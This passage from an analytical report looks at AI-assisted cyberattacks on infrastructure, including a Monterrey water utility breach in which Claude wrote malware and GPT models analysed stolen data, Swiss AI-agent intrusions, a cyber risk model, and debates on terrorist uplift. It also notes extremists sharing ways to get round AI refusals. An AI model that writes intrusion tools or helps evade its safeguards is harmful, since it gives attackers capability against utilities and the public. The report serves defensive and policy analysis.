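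AI most clearly did the work of a programmer. Claude wrote the attacker's 17,000-line main program and kept revising it when parts failed. Dragos estimates that this took hours instead of days or weeks. The GPT models did an analyst's job by processing the stolen data and writing up the results in Spanish. Claude also supplied the industrial knowledge needed to recognise the control systems within hours of the attacker entering the office network.

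Dragos found that the attacker's tools relied on techniques that anyone could already read about, so a skilled hacker could probably have done the same thing without AI, but more slowly. The victims' poor security also helped. The attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws in Mexican government systems, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

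Dragos thinks the attacker had no earlier plan to attack industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. If so, the AI drew the attacker's attention to a target they hadn't been looking for. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Judging by Monterrey, AI can still change which targets they try. This probably matters more for opportunists than for cells like the ELF's, which picked targets that fitted a grievance.

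The failure is hard to interpret. Dragos calls the route to the control systems "viable", but the attempt to use it failed. That step may have been too difficult, or the attacker, who was collecting tax records, may have had little interest in the water system and moved on. People who wanted to cut off a city's water would have had more reason to keep trying. The attacker also never got far enough to need an understanding of the physical process, so the case can't show whether AI would have supplied it.

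The case is more worrying for office networks. According to Expert Insights, the attacker took over hundreds of internal systems. With that much control, the attacker could presumably have wiped many of them, and may have stopped at theft because they wanted the data.

### Disagreement about the attacker's skill and motive

How much uplift the campaign demonstrates depends on the attacker's existing skill. AI would mainly have saved time for an experienced hacker, but it would have replaced years of training for a beginner.

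*Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026), an article for the research network GNET, describes a small group of hackers who knew something about cybersecurity but were unskilled compared with other attackers. Check Point Research describes a single operator who was after money. The Dark Reading article apparently called the attackers a "small hacktivist group", which would make this the closest known case to the small groups people worry about. Dragos does not identify the attacker.

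The attacker broke into at least nine organisations, partly by hand. That takes more patience than a beginner has, so it is some evidence of competence. Leaving the chat transcripts unprotected looks amateurish, but it isn't good evidence of poor technical skill, because someone can be good at breaking into networks and careless about hiding the evidence.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced similar intrusions and preparations between April and June 2026 aimed at a transport organisation, federal ministries, and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 discusses them alongside the earlier campaign but does not explicitly attribute them to the same people. In one intrusion, the attackers repeatedly had trouble collecting the data they wanted, and Unit 42 thinks they used AI to write the programs that solved the problem.

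Unit 42's evidence that the attackers used AI includes a numbered series of slightly different programs, but people also produce such series when they fix things by trial and error. An AI chat interface on the attackers' own server is better evidence. The attackers had left it open to the internet, which Unit 42 calls "a fundamental lack of operational maturity". Unit 42 considers such mistakes the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who use AI. These attackers got help from the models with the tasks they asked about, but evidently either didn't ask how to protect their own server or ignored the answer.

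The stolen data doesn't reveal the motive either, since the security company SOCRadar lists fraud, identity theft, coercion and political misuse among its possible uses. Hacktivists usually announce their successes, but the public learned of this breach from a security company. A financial motive therefore seems somewhat more likely, though this is still a guess.

### Cases since August 2026

Models improved a great deal after the Mexican campaign, and governments began to report AI-assisted attacks more often. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were preparing to interfere with industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents, and Recorded Future published research on an Iranian group's use of AI.

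| Case | Who acted | Evidence of AI use | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government bodies | Unknown, no known state backing | Recovered conversations and programs | Large-scale data theft |
| Monterrey water utility | Same attacker | Recovered conversations and programs | Office network breached, attempt on control systems failed |
| US industrial controllers | Unknown | Statement by US agencies | Reconnaissance and preparation, no reported disruption |
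| Swiss organisations | Unknown | Confirmation by the national cybersecurity agency | Four of five attacks succeeded, no major disruption |
| Iranian group | State hackers | AI software on servers the group probably uses | No attack in which researchers have confirmed a role for AI |

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a US warning from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, concerns energy, water, food and several other sectors. The agencies think the attackers are testing AI-generated programs and studying sites so they can cause disruption later. They believe AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working tools. They don't explain how they know AI generated the programs.

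The warning doesn't attribute the activity to anyone. According to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026), dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions about two weeks earlier, and Iranian hackers were the suspects. Brian Proctor, who runs an industrial security company, told Greig that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. He considers reconnaissance the first half of a disruptive operation and thinks the second half takes little effort. The pro-Russia groups' haphazard results suggest that it may be harder than he thinks.

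Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first notice on 24 November. According to the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the attackers used agents that search for weaknesses, choose tools and plan the next step themselves. The agents had compromised the victim's systems in every case known at the time. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, four of them successful. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The agency hasn't explained why the count changed.

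The four successes in five reported attacks don't show how often AI agents succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Even if the five attacks were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The agency also hasn't said whether any agent reached operational technology.

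The Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (May 2026) still called the scale of autonomous AI attacks "unclear". By late November the agency was confirming cases, and Italy's incident response team had seen AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News. Dragos had found no attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, but it based that conclusion on cases like the Monterrey intrusion, which ended in February. The newer reports have made the conclusion largely out of date for office networks, though it may still hold for physical disruption.

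Attack agents are also becoming easier to find. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running one free tool on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November, according to IntelFusions. These figures don't measure attacks, and some of the servers probably belong to security testers, who use the software legitimately. Only about one in six servers stayed online for the whole period.

### An Iranian group's use of AI

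The Iranian group in Recorded Future's research is probably part of the Shahid Kaveh unit, which France blames for the attack on shop refrigerators. In October 2024 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that were linked to the group and had been used to research industrial equipment and write programs. Two years later the group seems to have built AI into its own systems. Recorded Future found signs that it had set up software for working with several AI models, and IntelFusions reports that the software included chat applications for Persian speakers.

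The evidence is less conclusive than the Mexican transcripts. The group's servers communicated with servers that host Claude, but Recorded Future has not confirmed any specific misuse or determined whether AI played a part in the refrigeration attacks (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*).

The security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. If that is typical, learning about unfamiliar equipment now takes little time or money. But Claroty was repeating existing research, so it presumably knew what a good answer looked like. An attacker starting from nothing would have more trouble telling a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

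Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks geopolitics is driving the increase in industrial hacking more than AI is, and says the Iranians have "taken the gloves off". If he is right, their intent changed more than their capability, and attributing the whole increase to AI would overestimate how much it would help a small group whose intent had stayed the same.

### The commercial interest of security firms

Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that profit when organisations worry about hacking. Gambit announced $61 million in funding around the time it published its first findings on Mexico. Dragos recommends that utilities monitor their industrial networks and sells a product that does so. Claroty and Recorded Future also sell security services.

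Security companies' commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss them. Dragos reported a failed login even though it made the threat look less serious, and it criticised the hype about autonomous attacks on infrastructure. Its specific findings about who did what are probably more reliable than general statements about how much easier AI has made attacks, which are harder to check and more useful for selling products.

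Gambit's chief strategy officer said ChatGPT had produced thousands of reports with "ready-to-execute plans". The attacker may have used only a few of these reports, and plans labeled ready in ChatGPT's output were not necessarily good.

### Criminals are ahead of extremists

Neves concluded in June 2026 that extremists remained "significantly behind" cybercriminals in how skilfully and widely they used AI. Extremists mostly used it for translation, propaganda and some attack planning, while criminals used it to write malicious software and deceive victims. This fits the lack of known cases of radical environmentalists using AI to plan an attack.

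It is less clear how much AI has changed cybercrime itself. Neves cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. As with AI-assisted plots, much of that rise could reflect wider use of AI. Another company found that online discussion of using AI for malicious purposes rose by 1,500% in a single month, but talking about a tool is much easier than using it in an attack. Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied cybercrime communities in 2026 and found that AI had caused only limited disruption there.

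These findings can be compatible with the Mexican case, because one determined person can do a lot of damage with AI while most members of criminal forums carry on roughly as before. Some of this research may also be out of date because of the AI agents that governments began warning about in the autumn.

Criminals have good reasons to adopt AI first, because the money from successful attacks lets them attack repeatedly, learn from failures and pay for better tools. A cell that wants to commit one act of sabotage gets much less practice. Criminals also have little reason to destroy things unless they can demand payment to stop, so their progress mostly makes theft and extortion easier.

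Cybercriminals' tools can reach people with other aims. Neves describes a loose online network called the Com, in which some members belong both to successful cybercrime groups and to groups that promote violence for its own sake. People in this network already advertise AI tools for harassment and for finding victims' personal details. No one has reported that radical environmentalists belong to the network, but doxxing was the most common type of cyberattack by far-left and environmental activists in the US database. Radical environmentalists might therefore use such tools for doxxing before attempting sabotage.

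Several attack agents are free online, so activists wouldn't need criminal contacts to get one. Extremists could therefore adopt these agents sooner after criminals do than they did with earlier tools. The main obstacle might then be a lack of willingness within the group to use one.

States still account for most known attacks on infrastructure, at least in Britain. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. That leaves around 50 for criminals, hacktivists and everyone else. These figures predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the agency has seen since September.

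### Defenders and the small utility

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the free software that many servers run on, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In early November, British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

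The British government wants to use AI agents to defend the country's networks as well. Futurescot describes a planned "Cyber Shield" that would identify and respond to attacks on a national scale. But Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

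Faster attacks also hurt organisations that are slow to install repairs much more than those that install them quickly. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a flaw after its repair came out, and AI cuts this to one day. A utility that installs repairs after 60 days would be exposed for 59 days instead of 30, while a company that installs them within a day would not be exposed in either case. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted a growing divide of this kind between organisations that can keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that can't.

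Small utilities will often struggle to install updates both quickly and safely. The Swiss agency wants organisations to install critical updates for internet-connected systems within 24 hours. The US agencies, however, advise operators of industrial controllers to test every update before using it on working equipment, because a faulty update could interrupt the process. A large company can do both if it has spare equipment and staff. A water utility with one part-time technician may have to skip the testing or miss the 24-hour deadline.

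Some owners don't know that their equipment is connected to the internet, because an outside contractor set up the connection. An AI model could help them find out, but only if someone at the utility thinks to look. Attackers can scan thousands of utilities without knowing anything about them in advance. Attackers are therefore likely to benefit from AI before small utilities do.

Simple defences still work, so this advantage isn't inevitable. In *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026), Schütz says that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It also notes that current attack agents are easy to detect because they make so many attempts, though that only protects an organisation if somebody is watching. In Monterrey, the attacker had models from two leading AI companies but still didn't get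 past the login to the control systems.

For many small utilities, the quickest improvement would be to disconnect industrial equipment from the internet, which the US agencies recommend wherever possible. Disconnecting it works equally well against a person and an AI agent, and gives the utility more time to test updates. The contractors who installed the connections may be best placed to remove them, since one contractor can do it for many customers who would never have noticed the problem.

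## Risk models and expert assessments

Cases like the Monterrey intrusion aren't enough to estimate how much harm to expect from AI-assisted attacks in a typical year, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed or how many would have worked without AI. Researchers try to fill that gap with risk models, which combine separate estimates of the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting harm. Murray and colleagues published one of the first such models for AI-assisted hacking in December 2025.

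### How the model works

The model covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers divide each attack into stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

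P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stage n−1)

where each term after the first is the chance of completing a stage given that the attacker completed the one before.

The researchers estimate the risk at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline level, AI gives attackers no real help. The "state of the art" level represents the best models of October 2025, and the "saturated" level represents a hypothetical model that can do every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. The best models of October 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

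Baseline figures come from crime statistics, case studies, and reports by government agencies and security companies. The uplift figures are judgements, because no data connect benchmark scores to the number of companies hackers break into. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task and estimated how well an attacker using it would do. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers, and revised them.

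Each scenario needed 50 such estimates from every expert, so the nine experts covered only one, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A computer then drew many random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible annual losses.

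The paper measures the change in the number of attacks as

**volume uplift = (attempts per actor × actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor × actors, at baseline)**

If 100 attackers making 10 attempts each a year become 150 attackers making 20 each, attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. Volume uplift is therefore 3, even if every additional attempt fails.

### Results and their weaknesses

The AI of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and saturated AI raised them much further. The October 2025 AI produced the largest increase in the scenario of phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any of them. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, whereas the experiments with novices suggested that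 the least skilled gain most.

In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce expected losses. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or hinder attackers. But they also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average by itself, so at least part of the reduction is an artefact of the method.

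People and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that people predicted could be more than ten times what the simulated experts predicted. If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, most of the model's results understate the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

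The estimates for "state of the art" AI are also more than a year old, and the AI models that took over AISI's simulated networks in December 2026 are presumably closer to the saturated level. However, the risk model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve in response, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

### Why no scenario fits a small group

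Murray and colleagues grade attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity. Level 1 covers attempts by amateurs, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Amateurs appear only in the phishing scenario, where they are after money. The two sabotage scenarios, in which attackers cross from an office network into industrial controls, assume attackers at level 4.

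A small ideological group without trained hackers would be at level 1 but have the aims of the level 4 saboteurs. The researchers removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, so the model can't be used to test whether AI would allow unskilled people to commit this kind of sabotage. Excluding them was reasonable in 2025, but RAND's retest and AISI's newer results make it harder to justify, at least for the office-network part of such an attack.

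Adding the missing scenario would be difficult. If no amateurs attempt such attacks at the baseline, calculating volume uplift means dividing by zero. Analysts would have to guess, without historical data, how many people would start trying, a problem Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring harm in dollars is also awkward when a group's aim is political. A cell that hates one company won't switch to a richer or less protected victim, as a ransomware gang would.

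In the sabotage scenarios, as AI improved from the 2025 level to saturation, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones. But successful attacks on large facilities increased less than those on small ones, which suggests that AI could raise attackers' ambitions faster than their success.

### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 20 small groups each attempt cyber sabotage twice a year, and a successful attack does €1 million of damage on average. An attack has three steps: getting into a network, reaching the right system, and causing lasting damage. Without AI, the groups have a 25% chance at the first step, 20% at the second and 2% at the third. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the expected harm is

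20 groups × 2 attempts × 0.001 × €1,000,000 = €40,000 a year.

| Situation | Getting in | Reaching the system | Lasting damage | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% | 20% | 2% | 40 | 0.04 | €40,000 |
| Chatbot helps with the first step | 75% | 20% | 2% | 40 | 0.12 | €120,000 |
| Agent does the first two steps | 90% | 80% | 2% | 40 | 0.58 | €576,000 |
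| Agent does all three steps | 90% | 80% | 25% | 40 | 7.2 | €7.2 million |
| Agent does the first two steps, with more attempts | 90% | 80% | 2% | 200 | 2.9 | €2.9 million |

The chatbot triples the chance of getting in, which would look dramatic in an experiment that tested only that step. Expected harm also triples, but the groups still succeed only about once in eight years. Even if they always succeeded at the first two steps, the chance of a successful attack would not exceed 2%.

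Delegating the work to an agent makes more difference because it improves several steps at once and the improvements multiply. If the last step is wiping office computers, the agent may be able to do that too, and expected harm rises to 180 times the original figure. If the last step is disrupting an unfamiliar physical process, the agent might not help with it, and expected harm rises to about 14 times the original figure. People could disagree enormously about the danger of the same agent because they were imagining different last steps. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on measuring bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly produce more successful attacks.

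In the last row, the final step stays hard, but the agent is so cheap that each group tries ten times a year instead of twice. Volume uplift is 5, and expected harm also becomes five times as large. The effect on rare disasters may matter more. Suppose one successful attack in a hundred does €50 million of damage and the rest do about half a million each, which keeps the average at roughly €1 million. The chance of at least one such disaster within ten years is

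- 1 − (1 − 0.0144 × 0.01)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 5.6% with 40 attempts a year
- 1 − (1 − 0.0144 × 0.01)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 25% with 200 attempts a year

Without AI it would be about 0.4%. In this example, AI increases the number of successful attacks, which gives a rare outcome more chances to happen, but it does not make each attack more destructive.

The calculation treats attempts as independent, which real attempts aren't. If every group relies on the same flaw, repairing it could stop them all, but they could also all succeed in the same week if defenders haven't discovered it. The example also assumes that disasters are as rare with AI as without it. Murray and colleagues warn that their method may miss extreme losses, because experts find these hard to estimate intuitively, and suggest modelling them separately.

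### Efficiency or transformation

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who research protective security at Coventry University, made the sceptical case that Hadley answered. They mostly find that generative AI lets terrorists do faster what they could already do. Someone who researches a target with a chatbot relies largely on information that was already online. Propaganda becomes easier to make, but everyone else can make more content too, and the audience's attention is still limited. They find many scenarios in which AI invents a new method of attack, but little evidence that a chatbot's answer could lead to one in practice.

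Glazzard and his colleagues point to past warnings that proved wrong. In 2003 Tony Blair defended the coming invasion of Iraq partly by linking terrorism to weapons of mass destruction. In 2009 Barack Obama warned that terrorists might use a few keystrokes as "a weapon of mass disruption". Terrorists meanwhile turned to knives and vehicles. Glazzard and his colleagues worry that public alarm can reinforce itself, and that preparing for hypothetical attacks takes time and money from other counterterrorism work. They credit some forecasters, such as those who expected attackers to livestream their violence.

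The failed warnings are a good reason to distrust predictions based only on a scenario, but they are weaker evidence against a prediction whose mechanism researchers have tested. In 2009 nobody could show that a person without training could break into a network with a few typed instructions, and in 2026 RAND came close to showing it on practice systems. Still, Obama's warning failed partly because few terrorists tried such attacks, and an experiment on capability can't show whether more of them will try.

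Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian mostly agree with the sceptics in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. They quote the Coventry article approvingly and expect the effects of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They also note that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

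Byman and Subrahmanian put more weight on people with little training. They expect AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, and think even small improvements matter where lone actors are already a danger. They cite a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. According to a charge sheet that Indian investigators filed in May 2026, the main accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a device. Since YouTube was available anyway, the case doesn't show that the attack depended on AI.

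Most of this concerns physical attacks. CSIS discusses cyber disruption mainly as something a state like Iran might support, so its "modest" forecast isn't really an estimate for a small group with an AI agent.

In the strongest warning about such groups, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unrepaired systems "very soon, if not now". In Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026), analysts make the broader claim that advanced technologies now pose terrorist threats as dangerous as those of 2001. RAND's claim is easier to defend because it concerns a particular ability that its researchers tested.

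### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the apparent conflict comes from definitions. The Coventry researchers ask whether AI transforms terrorism, including recruitment and propaganda, while RAND asks whether a novice can break into a computer, so both could be right. The sceptics consider hacking by states and organised criminals a potentially much greater danger than AI-enabled terrorism. They also observe that no terrorist organisation has clearly carried out a destructive cyberattack, but this does not count attacks by state units or, depending on the definition of terrorism, by hacktivists such as the Belarusian Cyber Partisans.

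"Efficiency" is also ambiguous. In the invented example, a cheaper agent makes groups try five times as often, and the chance of a disaster within ten years rises from about one in eighteen to one in four. Someone could call that greater efficiency because each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before, though a government that had to deal with the result might well call it a transformation.

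Other differences arise because the assessments were written at different times, as with RAND's two reports. The sceptics and CSIS wrote no later than July 2026, before Switzerland confirmed attacks by AI agents and before AISI reported that a model had taken over its hardest network in every run. Their conclusions about chatbots may still hold, but newer evidence has weakened any general claim that AI offers attackers only faster research.

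Three disputed factual questions remain unanswered: how often an AI agent could turn access to an unfamiliar plant into lasting damage, how many people with a cause would attempt cyber sabotage if it became easy, and whether defenders will adopt AI quickly enough. Murray and colleagues left improved defences out of their model because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, whereas CSIS expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism as well. Both expectations could come true, since police may get better at finding plotters while a small water company remains easy to break into.

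### What governments expect

Official assessments in the United States and Europe identify lone actors and small groups as the most common or most likely source of terrorist attacks. In its 2026 assessment, released in March, the US intelligence community judges that lone attackers inspired by extremist ideologies are the most likely terrorist threat to the country, according to Fox News' *Lone wolf attackers pose most likely terror threat*. It also judges that al-Qaeda and Islamic State still want to attack the United States but have become much less able to carry out complex plots. The assessment covers terrorism under threats to the homeland and AI in a separate part on technology, according to Wang (2026) in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*.

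Calling lone actors the "most likely" attackers is a claim about how often they will attack, not how much damage they will do. They could be the most likely because organised groups have become weaker, even if individuals are no more capable than before. Byman and Margolis, in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, also see the US threat as coming mainly from lone actors and loose networks. They add that many of these people hold niche or mixed ideologies that fit traditional counterterrorism analysis poorly, and that the country is cutting counterterrorism investment. Small groups could therefore face weaker policing while AI eases some of their other constraints.

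Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, 24 of them jihadist. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small, self-formed cells using relatively simple methods. Europol found extremists using AI to make and edit propaganda, and chatbots to boost recruitment and spread their material. Much of the AI-generated content was hateful but legal, partly because most AI tools refuse to produce illegal material. Users shared ways to get around these refusals.

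The count of 45 attacks is a poor measure of sabotage. Each country decides under its own law what to report as terrorism, and Europol leaves other extremist violence out of its totals. A fire that blacks out part of a city may or may not be counted, depending on how prosecutors classify it. Europol also warns that hostile actors use proxies who may not know whose aims they serve. This makes it harder to tell a small group's attack from a state's, but unlike the people behind a front persona, these attackers may sincerely believe they are acting for themselves.

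In Britain, Jonathan Hall has forecast incremental gains for terrorists from AI, while the NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly. These can both be true if hackers are using AI agents while most terrorists still use chatbots. The threat from small groups would then depend on how soon some of them start using agents.

### AI as a source of grievance

All these assessments treat AI as a tool. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who teaches at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that AI could also give people new reasons for violence, whether or not they use it themselves. If he is right, AI would change intent as well as capability.

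Veilleux-Lepage groups the possible grievances into economic, political, and personal ones. The economic grievances cover lost jobs, wealth concentrated in a few companies, and data centres that use local electricity and water. The political ones include surveillance, AI in war, and the belief that governments are failing to control a technology that could end humanity. A personal grievance could be the death of a relative after long conversations with a chatbot.

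An "accountability gap" supposedly distinguishes AI from earlier technologies. When an automated system refuses someone's benefits, there may be no identifiable person who made the decision. Veilleux-Lepage thinks anger may then shift to visible targets, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a building. The argument is plausible, but it has long been hard to blame one person for harm caused by factory owners and bureaucracies, so AI may only add to an existing problem.

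Two attacks in April 2026 seemed to fit the theory. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre project less than a week earlier, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Investigators said he had a list of names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably lead to human extinction. These allegations had not been proven in court when Veilleux-Lepage described them.

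In a third case that month, a warehouse worker in California allegedly set fire to the building in a protest about pay, causing an estimated $500 million of damage. The worker did not mention AI, so the case is weak evidence for the theory. But if the estimate is right, one person with a grievance did about 40 times as much damage as the Vail fire (not adjusted for inflation) without needing AI or advanced skill.

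Veilleux-Lepage accepts that hundreds of millions of people may have such grievances, but only a handful have allegedly acted on them. The theory therefore describes a background condition and can't predict how many attacks will follow. A few incidents in one month don't establish a trend either, especially since attacks on politicians and company executives happened before AI became controversial.

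The closest precedent suggests that a new grievance can spread quickly. In spring 2020, a false theory linked 5G phone masts to Covid-19, and attackers destroyed about 90 masts in Britain. They needed only a reason to act and a nearby target, not a new capability. In the four-factor product, a grievance like this mainly increases the number of actors. If AI also makes each attempt more likely to succeed, the two effects multiply. For example, doubling the number of actors and tripling their chance of success would increase the expected harm sixfold.

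The two effects need not occur together. The attackers in the April cases allegedly chose guns and fire, which require little technical help, so a rise in such attacks would not be evidence of uplift.

Also in CTC Sentinel, Veilleux-Lepage warns against treating criticism of AI as a sign of extremism. Most opponents are peaceful and many of their complaints are justified, and treating them as suspects could convince more people that legal protest is useless. Legal protest often works against data centres, at least. Opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects between March and June 2025. If people are more likely to turn to violence when they see no lawful way to be heard, these victories should reduce the risk.
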